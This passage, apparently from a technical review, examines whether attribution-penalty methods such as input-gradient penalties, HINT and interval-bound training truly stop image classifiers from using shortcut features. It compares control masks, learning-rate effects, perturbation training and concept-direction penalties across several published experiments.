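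The human cues improved the attributions only slightly. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region with the highest sensitivity was among the three most relevant ones. With human cues, 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this criterion, more than with any of the controls. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10. For SCR, irrelevant cues gave a higher correlation (0.06) than human cues did (0.03).

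These low figures show that HINT and SCR hardly changed the attributions, so the experiment does not show that a penalty would fail to help if it changed them substantially. It is still strong evidence that the two methods' gains on this dataset did not depend on the content of the cues. The experiment does not cover shortcuts inside the image that a mask can outline exactly. It also had no control network fine-tuned on the same examples without the added loss, so some of the effect could come from the extra training.

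Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy, arguing that a model that truly used the image would not lose much of it. But the regression shows that a model can lose training accuracy when it no longer relies on a useful shortcut. The fall in accuracy on VQAv2 is stronger evidence, because the network also did worse on new questions there.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) accept in *VisFIS* that earlier gains persisted with random supervision, but report that a different combination of objectives produces meaningful gains. They train the network to answer correctly when it sees only the important parts of the image, to be maximally uncertain when it sees none of them, to give the same answer when the unimportant parts change, and to match its attributions to human ones. Accuracy improved both on shifted data and on data like the training set. Forgetting the usual answers does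 not easily explain an improvement on both, because it lowered accuracy on data like the training set in the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues. However, only the last of the four objectives constrains attributions, while the others constrain predictions on altered images, so the improvement does not show that the attribution term works on its own.

### A greyscale image as the target

Hints of the same problem appear in image classification. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier together with a second network that produces a map of the relevant pixels. They penalised differences between this map and the classifier's Grad-CAM map. To test whether the learned map matters, they replaced it with the output of a general-purpose segmentation model, and then with a greyscale copy of the image. With the greyscale copy as the target, the penalty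 favours high attribution wherever the image is bright. The table gives test accuracy in percent on four collections of photographs.

| Target for the attributions | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| Segmentation | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Greyscale image | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| Learned map | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

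On VOC2007, the greyscale image worked as well as the learned map. Someone who saw only the first and last rows would credit the 1.3-point gain to a better choice of relevant pixels. By AUC, however, the learned map did better, scoring 82.18 compared with 79.15 for the greyscale image and 77.41 for no target.

On the other three collections, the greyscale target gave lower accuracy than no target. Hong and colleagues write that both substitute targets improve on training without guidance, but most of the accuracies with these targets are lower than without guidance. The comparison also uses test images from the same collection as the training images, so it does not show how much of the method's gain on shifted data depends on the learned map.

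### Learning rates and attributions

Attributions can move away from a shortcut without any mask or attribution penalty. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. One of their datasets, Double MNIST, puts two digits in each image. The dim digit on the left determines the label, and the brighter one on the right matches it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with a larger learning rate relied more on the dim digit and were more accurate on test images where the bright digit was uninformative.

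Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern with several other datasets and types of network, including a vision transformer trained on photographs of faces. Their main attribution method, integrated gradients, showed attributions shifting from the shortcut to the intended feature. They also compared the learning rate with other settings, including batch size, momentum and penalties on the weights. Large learning rates did as well as these or better on a combination of robustness, use of the intended feature and how far the network could be compressed.

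Their explanation starts with the observation that networks tend to learn the shortcut first. At that stage, a network classifies most training images correctly but fails on the few where the shortcut misleads. Large steps make the logits grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident. Cross-entropy then falls almost to zero on the correctly classified images and keeps rising on the others.

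This effect can be strong. Suppose there are two classes, the shortcut misleads in 2.5% of the images, and the network always follows it. If the logits of the two classes differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 on each image the network gets right and 2.13 on each one it gets wrong, so the misleading images account for 30% of the total loss. If the logits differ by 6, they account for 98%. Training then concentrates on the images where the shortcut misleads, much as if someone had found them and given them more weight.

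This mechanism needs training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Decoy MNIST has none, so the mechanism cannot explain the gains there. The X-ray tasks of Viviano and colleagues do have such examples, so differences in learning rate could have affected their comparison between methods. However, ActDiff was trained with a very low learning rate on the view task, and Barsbey and colleagues would recommend a high one.

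### When the control fails

Regularisation alone does not explain every gain, because a penalty with the wrong content often helps less than one with the right content. In Nagano and colleagues' bird-localisation task, penalties using random masks or a mask over every pixel did worse than no penalty. The greyscale target failed on three of the four collections.

Dowling, Piland and colleagues (2026), in *VISER*, ran a larger comparison on iris spoof detection, this time including a network trained on labels alone. They left each of seven types of fake or abnormal eye out of the training data in turn, and trained 12 networks for each type. Every attribution penalty was the mean squared difference between the network's class activation map and a target map, and the penalties differed only in where the target map came from.

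They set the threshold so that the network rejected 1% of real eyes, and measured the share of attacks it missed. The network trained on labels alone missed 77.8% of attacks on average. The table shows how much each target changed that share, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Target map | Change in missed attacks |
|---|---|
| Automatic outline of the iris | +1.2 |
| Hand annotations, unblurred | +2.5 |
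| Hand annotations, as spread out as the eye-tracking maps | +1.1 |
| Hand annotations, more spread out | +1.4 |
| Eye tracking, whole viewing period | −8.9 |
| Eye tracking, first impression, with stray glances removed | −10.6 |

The loss has the same form in every row, so penalising differences from a map is not enough to produce the gain. The sharpness of the map does not explain it either, because Dowling and colleagues blurred the hand annotations to three different degrees and none of the blurred versions helped. They suggest that eye tracking picks up subtle cues that people leave out when they mark an image by hand.

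The averages make the results look more certain than they are. Eye tracking helped a great deal with printed irises and artificial eyes, but results varied so much across types that the confidence interval for the best method's pooled error rate runs from 42% to 93%. The hand annotations used as a control also contain meaningful information, because they record people's judgements about the same images. Shuffled eye-tracking maps, like the control that Knights used, would be a more direct test.

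Rajput tested deliberately wrong penalties, and the results depend on the task. The first two rows of the table use pictures of clothing with noise added along 16 known directions. Rajput imposed the constraint outright in the first row and used an ordinary penalty in the second. The task in the third row is to recognise physical activities from motion sensors, and in the fourth it is to recognise pieces of code that do the same thing after someone has renamed the variables. The first two rows give accuracy in percent, and the others give balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

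| Task | No penalty | Wrong directions | All directions | Right directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, outright constraint | 39.9 | 44.1 | 65.5 | 75.8 |
| Clothing, ordinary penalty | 44.0 | 61.8 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| Activity recognition | 27.9 | 34.9 | 40.8 | 41.0 |
| Renamed code | 77.3 | 68.8 | – | 87.3 |

The choice of directions mattered a great deal when Rajput imposed the constraint outright. It mattered much less with an ordinary penalty on the same kind of images, where penalising the wrong directions achieved 17.8 of the 20.6 points gained by penalising the right ones. Work on attribution penalties almost always relies on ordinary penalties, so a mask can contain the right information and still add little to what the penalty would have done with any other mask.

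The control hurt performance most clearly in the code task, where the wrong penalty targeted the parts of the code that carry the meaning and the network did worse than with no penalty. This result comes from a single training run per method.

In one of Rajput's tasks, the gain did not require a penalty. A speech recogniser had a word error rate of 23.3% with ordinary training, 14.6% with a penalty on the right directions and 14.0% with a penalty on the wrong directions. A second run of ordinary training on the same data reached 13.9%. Without this second run, the gain would have looked like a regularisation effect.

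A control penalty that does worse than the baseline shows that not just any penalty helps, but comparing against it can make the correct mask look better than it is. The regression shows this when the shortcut has noise of variance 0.1. The model then uses both features even without a penalty, and its test error is 1.04. With λ = 1, a mask on the shortcut lowers the error to 0.24, a uniform penalty lowers it to 0.64, and a mask on the intended feature raises it to 1.66. The correct mask beats the wrong one by 1.42, but 0.62 of that gap comes from the wrong mask raising the error above the baseline. The correct mask beats the uniform penalty by only 0.40.

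## Does a small attribution mean the model has stopped using a feature?

A network can satisfy an attribution penalty almost perfectly and keep using the shortcut. The penalty acts on gradients at the training examples, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in a feature, but reliance depends on how the score responds to realistic ones. If an X-ray contains a hospital's metal token, a small gradient shows only that making the token slightly brighter would hardly change the score. Removing the token could still change it a lot.

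### Flat at every training point

Heo and colleagues showed that a network can still use a feature whose attribution is small. They trained a small network on two features, with the intended one on the horizontal axis and the shortcut on the vertical axis. A network that ignores the shortcut has a vertical decision boundary. When they penalised the gradient with respect to the shortcut, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between the points, so changing only a point's shortcut value could still change its predicted class. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

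Their first theorem explains the need for smoothing. It replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, in which the values at two points x and x̃ have the covariance

$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\ell_i^2}\Big)$$

The length scale ℓᵢ is roughly the distance over which the function can change noticeably along feature i. Heo and colleagues give 1/ℓᵢ² a Gamma distribution with mean α/β, so a small α/β means long length scales and smooth functions. They fit the function to the labels and also require its derivative with respect to the shortcut x₂ to be zero at every training point. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut moves by δ:

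$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

Here Θ stands for an expression that grows in proportion to the terms in brackets. The bound shrinks only if α/β does, so a zero gradient at the training points isn't enough to shrink it unless the function is also smooth. The theorem is better read as an illustration than as a guarantee that the output will change, because the constant in Θ depends on the labels. For example, if every label is 0, the fitted function is 0 everywhere.

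Suppose there is one training point, with label y, and the length scale is fixed at ℓ₂. Moving the shortcut by δ from its training value changes the output from y to y·exp(−δ²/2ℓ₂²). The slope at the training point is zero, but moving the shortcut by one length scale reduces the output by 39%. To keep the change below 1%, the length scale has to be at least about seven times the size of the move.

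Designers of a deep network cannot choose a separate length scale for each feature, so smoothing the network with weight decay makes it less responsive to the intended features as well as the shortcut.

### Training on altered features

Instead of penalising gradients, Heo and colleagues change the masked features during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. With ℓ as the cross-entropy, the loss for an example is

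$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\gamma\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+m\cdot\epsilon),y\big)$$

The second term is the loss under the most harmful change of at most κ to each masked feature. Finding that change exactly is too slow for a deep network, so they tried three approximations:

- Random noise averages the loss over several random changes.
- Worst-case search starts from the training image and takes seven steps that each increase the loss.
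- Interval bounds start with the range of values that each masked feature may take and compute the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. The network then trains on the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logits for the others.

Interval bounds cover every allowed change, but they become too wide to be useful in large networks. On the skin-lesion photographs, training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 4.9 times for worst-case search.

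Theorem 2 uses the same Gaussian process to bound the effect of this kind of training:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\;\le\;2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

C, which measures coverage, is the largest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to one on which the trained model has a small loss. The other two quantities are f_max, the largest output, and δ_max, the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to a training point. If training covers the whole range of the shortcut, C is close to zero and the output hardly changes, even if α/β is large. The theorem does not show that training will achieve this coverage.

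Coverage is hard to achieve when many features are masked. In Proposition 1, D irrelevant features all equal the label y, and one intended feature equals y plus noise of variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The best linear model then gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(D + K) and the intended feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 4, one irrelevant feature gets 20% of the total weight, but a hundred together get 96%. Averaging cancels most of their noise, so together they predict the label better than the intended feature does.

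This result applies to random noise, not to perturbation training in general. A gradient penalty with λ = 1 would produce the same weights, since it is equivalent to training with random noise in a linear model. An exact worst-case search would avoid the problem because it could push all the irrelevant features in the same direction at once. But in a deep network, Heo and colleagues can only approximate the worst case, and doing so gets harder as the number of masked features grows.

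### Why combining the two methods helped

Heo and colleagues built a harder decoy task than Ross and colleagues' grey square. Half of each image is a digit and the other half is a coloured decoy, and the two halves swap places at random. The decoy's colour reveals the label in training but corresponds to a different digit in the test images. Heo and colleagues also used photographs of plant leaves, in which the background is the shortcut, and the skin-lesion photographs. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent, each the mean of three runs.

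| Training method | Decoy, average | Decoy, worst | Leaves, average | Leaves, worst | Lesions, average | Lesions, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 76.4 | 60.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 | 77.1 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 78.7 | 64.4 |
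| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | 75.1 | 64.2 |
| Search and penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 79.6 | 67.5 |
| Bounds and penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

On the decoy task, the gradient penalty and interval bounds each reached about 70% accuracy alone, and almost 100% together. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the gradient on the decoy half of each training image and its ratio to the gradient on the digit half. With the gradient penalty, the median gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 and the ratio was 0.26. With interval bounds, the median was 6.7 and the ratio was 0.05.

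The decoy's gradient was almost 3,000 times larger in the network trained with interval bounds, although both networks were about equally accurate. The absolute size of an attribution is therefore a poor measure of reliance. For example, multiplying all logits by ten multiplies their gradients by ten without changing any of the network's answers.

The ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's is more informative than the decoy's gradient alone. The penalty also shrank the digit's gradient, to roughly 0.009, so the decoy still had about a quarter as much influence as the digit. Interval bounds preserved a strong response to the digit but left some response to the decoy. With both methods together, the decoy's gradient was small in absolute terms and relative to the digit's.

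The accuracy of the combined methods depended on the settings. It fell from 96.9% to 75.5% when the penalty was very weak, and to 58.5% when the allowed changes were very small. Heo and colleagues chose the settings using validation images with the same misleading decoys as the test images. On the other two datasets, combining the methods made less difference, and on the leaf images, worst-case search did slightly better without the penalty.

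The leaf experiment also provides the most direct evidence that a model with a small gradient for a feature may still respond to larger changes in it. The main test replaced the background with a uniform colour, but Heo and colleagues also tested the networks with noise added to the background. When the noise had variance 1, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% for the network trained with the gradient penalty alone, close to the 67.2% for the one trained with search and the penalty combined. When the variance was 30, the first network's accuracy fell to 34.8%, much lower than the second's 50.8%.

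On skin lesions, networks that relied less on the patch missed more cancers. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on malignant ones from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining search with the penalty gave 69.6% and 70.4%, which is better than the penalty alone on both groups but still worse than an ordinary network on malignant lesions. The standard deviations are as large as 11 points, so the exact trade-off is uncertain.

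Heo and colleagues then replaced the patches in benign photographs with a plain colour similar to skin. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search, and from 99.6% to 82.5% for the one trained with bounds and penalty. Both networks probably still used the patch, even though their training was meant to make them ignore it.

### Relative core sensitivity

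Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, measure reliance by adding random noise to one region of an image at a time. If a network does not use a region, noise there should not affect its accuracy. Let a_C be the accuracy when the noise is outside the core region, which contains the intended features, and a_S the accuracy when it is inside. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is

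$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_C+a_S}{2}$$

The denominator corrects for general robustness to noise. If a network's average accuracy ā is 0.9, its two accuracies can differ by at most 0.2, because neither can exceed 1. With an average of 0.5, they can differ by as much as 1. RCS is the network's actual gap divided by the largest gap possible at its average accuracy, so it is at most 1, and it is 0 if noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions.

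Singla and colleagues built a dataset with more than a million masks for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet so that they could apply the measure at scale. They took visual features from the units of a trained network and asked crowd workers whether each feature belonged to the object or to its surroundings. Then they trained ResNet-50 networks in four ways. The table gives averages over four runs, with accuracies in percent.

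| Training method | Clean images | Noise outside the core | Noise inside the core | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.4 | 52.0 | 12.1 | 0.62 |
| Random noise outside the core | 73.7 | 59.2 | 11.5 | 0.69 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 75.1 | 54.4 | 12.4 | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0 | 63.9 | 9.0 | 0.76 |

Combining the methods again worked better than either alone. The penalty by itself hardly changed RCS, perhaps because Singla and colleagues penalise the gradient of the loss, which is almost zero on images that the network classifies correctly and confidently. Networks trained with noise also have an advantage on this test, since the test images have the same kind of noise in the same places.

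On a smaller version with six classes, Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised RCS from 47.9 to 52.5, out of a best possible 100, but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Combining the search with the penalty gave an RCS of 65.0 and an accuracy of 94.6%. When they added noise outside the core region, the network trained with only the gradient penalty lost less accuracy than an ordinary network, but because it started lower, it still classified fewer images correctly (82.2% compared with 87.5%).

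### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training example instead of only the example itself. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|m\cdot\nabla_x f(x+m\cdot\xi)\big\|$$

This is the largest masked gradient that the network has anywhere within a distance ε of the example, when only masked features change. They justify it with a Taylor expansion. If Δ is a change in the masked features and H is the matrix of second derivatives, then

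$$f(x+\Delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\!\top}H\Delta$$

Ross and colleagues' penalty limits the ∇f(x) term. The H term describes how the gradient changes between x and x + Δ, and it can be large when Δ is large.

If no masked gradient in the neighbourhood exceeds G, Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the output changes by at most Gε(1 + ε/2). Their derivation wrongly assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits H. For example, the slope of 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Their conclusion still holds, because the change in output is the sum of the small changes along the straight path from x to x + Δ, where the slope never exceeds G. The output therefore changes by at most Gε, which is a tighter limit than theirs.

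This limit applies only to changes of size ε or less around the training examples. It also requires finding the largest gradient, which Ghitu and colleagues approximate in three ways. The first samples random changes and keeps the one that gives the largest gradient, and the second searches for such a change step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. The third uses interval bounds on the forward and backward passes to calculate an upper bound, which overestimates the maximum.

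As printed, the formulas for all three measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example. The penalty would therefore be zero for a network that depended on the shortcut in a perfectly linear way, because its gradient is the same everywhere. The formulas match the stated aim only if training also penalises the gradient at the example.

Ghitu and colleagues used the original decoy task with a grey square in a corner, a similar one made from small images of skin conditions, and two of the datasets that Heo and colleagues used. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

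| Training method | Decoy digits | Decoy skin conditions | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient penalty at the example | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Heo's bounds and penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Largest gradient, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Largest gradient, step-by-step search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
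| Largest gradient, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The version with interval bounds did better than earlier methods on all four datasets, though its lead on skin lesions was tiny. The other two versions were less consistent. On leaves, random sampling had a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with 1 point for interval bounds. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of each image, another way to make attributions more stable, improved little on the original penalty and did worse on leaves.

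Ghitu and colleagues also calculated how much the gradient could vary when features change. On skin lesions, the original penalty reduced this from 0.42 to 0.0017 in the masked region, but also from 0.45 to 0.002 elsewhere. This supports Heo and colleagues' diagnosis that the penalty makes a network less responsive to everything. On the decoy digits, interval bounds gave 0.93 for the masked region and 39.4 for the rest, so the network became stable only in the masked region.

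Ordinary training choices also affect how much a gradient varies around an example. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links smaller learning rates to sharper solutions, where small input changes alter gradient attributions more. People can also deliberately alter a network's attribution maps without changing its predictions.

### Weight decay and missing masks

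When Ghitu and colleagues removed masks from part of the training data and kept everything else the same, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that used weight decay. On the decoy digits, however, these methods became less accurate when the amount of weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Ghitu and colleagues suggest that in many earlier methods weight decay may have done more than the masks to prevent reliance on the shortcut, or was at least necessary. Their ordinary-training baseline used no regularisation, so weight decay may account for part of the penalty's apparent 63-point gain on the decoy digits.

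A second experiment reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of images with masks. The original penalty got much worse as masks became scarcer, while the version with interval bounds stayed accurate until there were no masks left. The original penalty's decline probably came from the reduction in weight decay, because missing masks had hardly affected it when weight decay stayed the same. The result is therefore weak evidence that the version with interval bounds needs fewer masks.

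The version with interval bounds needed no weight decay on the decoy digits and failed without masks, so it is a clearer case of a penalty whose effect comes from its masks. However, its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers without retuning the method.

Errors in the masks mattered more than missing masks. Enlarging the masks did the most damage because they then covered intended features, while shrinking them had little effect.

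### Units that are switched off

Saturation is a common reason for a gradient to be zero when a feature still matters. A ReLU unit outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold, so a unit that is off at a training example adds nothing to the gradient, but it may switch on when the feature changes. Active units can also cancel each other out. Suppose u is 1 when a patch is present and 0 when it is absent, and the network computes

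$$f(u)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.25)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u-0.75)$$

At u = 0 both units are off, and at u = 1 their slopes of 2 and −2 cancel. The gradient is therefore zero for every image, with or without a patch, but the patch still changes the output from 0 to 1. Training can reach such a solution by shifting the thresholds and leaving the weights large.

Heo and colleagues analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer whose masked gradients are exactly zero at all training examples. They found that its output can still change by an amount proportional to the size of the change in the features times the sum of the squared weights. This is another reason the original penalty needs weight decay. Penalising the largest gradient nearby would also expose the patch in the example, since the slope is 2 between u = 0.25 and u = 0.75.

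With a baseline of u = 0, integrated gradients would give the patch its full attribution of 1. But on Heo and colleagues' decoy task, a penalty on integrated gradients reached only 26.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% for input gradients. Combining the integrated-gradients penalty with worst-case search raised accuracy to 80.5%.

### Shortcuts that a mask cannot separate

An attribution map can also look right because the shortcut is inside the region where the mask allows attributions. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared three kinds of shortcut by placing pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The shortcut that predicted the type of clothing was a coloured square in a corner in one version, the kind of background in another, and a colour tint over the whole image, including the clothing, in the third. The masks allowed attributions only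 on the clothing.

Across these tests, attribution penalties raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on shifted data by at most 1.6 points. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It worked best for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, and less well for the tint, which remains visible on the clothing after the background is removed. These gains are optimistic estimates, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shifted test set. Combining all their objectives did not reliably beat the best single one.

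Colour is hard to penalise with a mask because the same pixels carry an object's colour and its shape, so masking a coloured digit would also penalise the use of its shape. Gupta and colleagues instead apply the penalty to a concept's direction in a hidden layer. They learned this direction either from the network itself or from a larger network already trained on many kinds of image. They compared several methods on decoy squares, digit colours and digit textures. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

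| Training method | Corner squares | Digit colour | Digit texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.8 | 0.1 | 11.2 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 99.0 | 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 97.2 | 31.0 | 10.2 |
| Concept direction from the same network | 87.5 | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Concept direction from a larger network | 98.6 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| Larger network, plus input-gradient penalty | 99.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 |

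The input-gradient penalty almost eliminated errors caused by the squares but had no effect on errors caused by colour. The larger network helped because all zeros in the original network's training data were red, so the original network's direction for "red" was partly a direction for "zero". Even the best method got only about half of the digits right when their colours were inverted, so it reduced the reliance on colour without removing it.

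In one experiment, a network was trained to classify gender from photographs of young women and old men, so the shortcut was age. Age affects the same parts of the face that the network needs to classify gender. The concept penalty raised accuracy on old women and young men from 56.9% to 63.0%.

A concept penalty can also be low when the network still uses the concept. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) points out that the direction that best separates images with and without a concept may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose one unit responds to the concept plus some noise, and a second unit responds only to the same noise. Subtracting the second unit from the first separates the images best, so the penalty uses the direction (1, −1), but the concept changes the activations along (1, 0). A network that adds the two units has zero gradient along (1, −1) but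 still responds fully to the concept.

To remedy this, *From Hope to Safety* calculates the direction from the correlation between each unit's activation and the concept label, which gives (1, 0) in this example. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that directions of this kind reduced sensitivity to unwanted features the most. One of its tests used a difference in brightness across whole X-rays of children's hands, which it describes as impossible to localise.

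Some features are both hard to locate and invisible to people. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people see no sign of it. Nobody could draw a mask for such a feature, but images labelled by sex could still provide a concept direction.

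Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared a gradient penalty on concept directions with other corrections, using small datasets with very strong shortcuts. Many of the methods required labels showing which images contained the shortcut. These labels were a practical obstacle, because an automated tool for finding them struggled with complex features. The validation data also contained so few images in which the shortcut misled the network that choosing a penalty strength was unreliable. The most consistent method in their comparison added edited images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the class label, without constraining gradients.

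## Does a gain show that the attributions are faithful?

Ross and colleagues reasoned that if attributions describe what a network relies on, correcting the attributions should also correct the network. A gain on shifted data doesn't prove that the attributions were faithful, because it can have other causes. It can still be evidence of faithfulness, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the same gain would be if the attributions were unfaithful.

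### How much a gain should change a belief

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let F be the claim that the attributions are faithful and G the observation of a gain. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F\mid G)}{P(\neg F\mid G)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}\times\frac{P(G\mid F)}{P(G\mid\neg F)}$$

The gain multiplies the odds by the last fraction. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration, and the last two columns start from a belief of 50%.

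| Observation | Probability if faithful | Probability if not | Factor on the odds | Belief after a gain | Belief after no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over no penalty | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
| Gain over a random mask | 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 92% | 30% |

A gain over training without a penalty is very weak evidence that the attributions are faithful, because a penalty can help through regularisation alone. For example, the meaningless cues that Shrestha and colleagues tried worked as well as human cues. Regularisation alone is less likely to produce a gain over a penalty that uses a random mask, so such a gain is much stronger evidence.

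The factor of 12 depends heavily on the 5% chance that unfaithful attributions would beat a random mask. If that chance were 30%, the factor would be 2 and the belief would rise only to 67%. The 30% figure may be closer to the truth, since a penalty can use the information in a mask even if the attributions are wrong.

### Three conclusions from the same gain

A gain is good evidence that the attribution can be used to steer training, but not that it was faithful to the original network or is faithful to the penalised one.

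Suppose an attribution method scores every feature correctly, except that it divides the shortcut's score by 100. Its maps would hide the shortcut. But the penalty squares the score, so making λ 10,000 times larger would give the same penalty as correct scores, and the network would stop using the shortcut. The control, a random mask, would do worse, so this unfaithful method would also pass that comparison.

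Researchers usually apply the penalty from the first training step, when the weights are still random, and train the unpenalised network in a separate run. The penalty therefore constrains the attributions of a series of partly trained networks, none of which is the unpenalised network. A gain is evidence about the unpenalised network's attribution map only if the attribution method is about equally faithful for that network and the partly trained ones. The evidence is more direct when researchers start from a trained network and penalise what its own map highlights.

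Penalising a network's attribution map makes the map weaker evidence that the network ignores the shortcut. Suppose that after ordinary training, the shortcut's attribution score is near zero in 90% of the networks that ignore the shortcut and in 1% of those that use it. A score near zero then multiplies the odds that a network ignores the shortcut by 90. A strong penalty pushes the score towards zero in almost every network, sometimes by removing the network's reliance on the shortcut and sometimes only by flattening the gradient at the training points. If the percentages become 99% and 90%, a score near zero multiplies the odds by only 1.1. The penalty also does not apply to the unmasked features, so a gain does not test whether the map ranks them correctly.

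The absence of a gain does not prove that the attributions are unfaithful either. With the figures in the table, it roughly halves the odds that they are faithful. Even with faithful attributions, there may be no gain because the mask misses the shortcut, the penalty is too weak, the intended feature is too hard to learn, or no shortcut reduces accuracy. For example, the input-gradient penalty of Viviano and colleagues was probably too weak for its poor result to be evidence that input gradients are unfaithful.

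### Examining a corrected network with other methods

One way to avoid relying on an optimised map is to inspect the network with an attribution method that was not used to train it. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) did this for six ways of correcting a network on Decoy MNIST. XIL stands for explanatory interactive machine learning, in which a user corrects a model by commenting on its explanations. The paper used input gradients, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of an image.

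For each image, they kept the positive attributions, scaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and counted how many of the decoy square's pixels exceeded a threshold. The table gives this count as a percentage of the square's pixels, averaged over five runs, and lower is better.

| Training method | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
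| Input-gradient penalty | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | 2.0 | 15.2 | 17.8 | 37.7 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 15.0 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 |
| Corrected copies | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |

All six methods restored most of the accuracy lost to the square. The network trained with the input-gradient penalty had a perfect score when measured by input gradients, but LIME still highlighted a third of the square. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that a low score from the attribution method used in training is not a suitable test of whether the network has stopped using the square. They read the remaining scores as evidence that it still relies on wrong reasons.

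The last row suggests a milder reading, that the remaining LIME and Grad-CAM scores may be close to what these methods give for any network that makes little use of the square. Training on corrected copies involves no attributions, and it produced a network as accurate as one trained without decoys. LIME and Grad-CAM still highlighted slightly more of the square for that network than for the one with the input-gradient penalty. No combination of penalties brought LIME's score below 27%.

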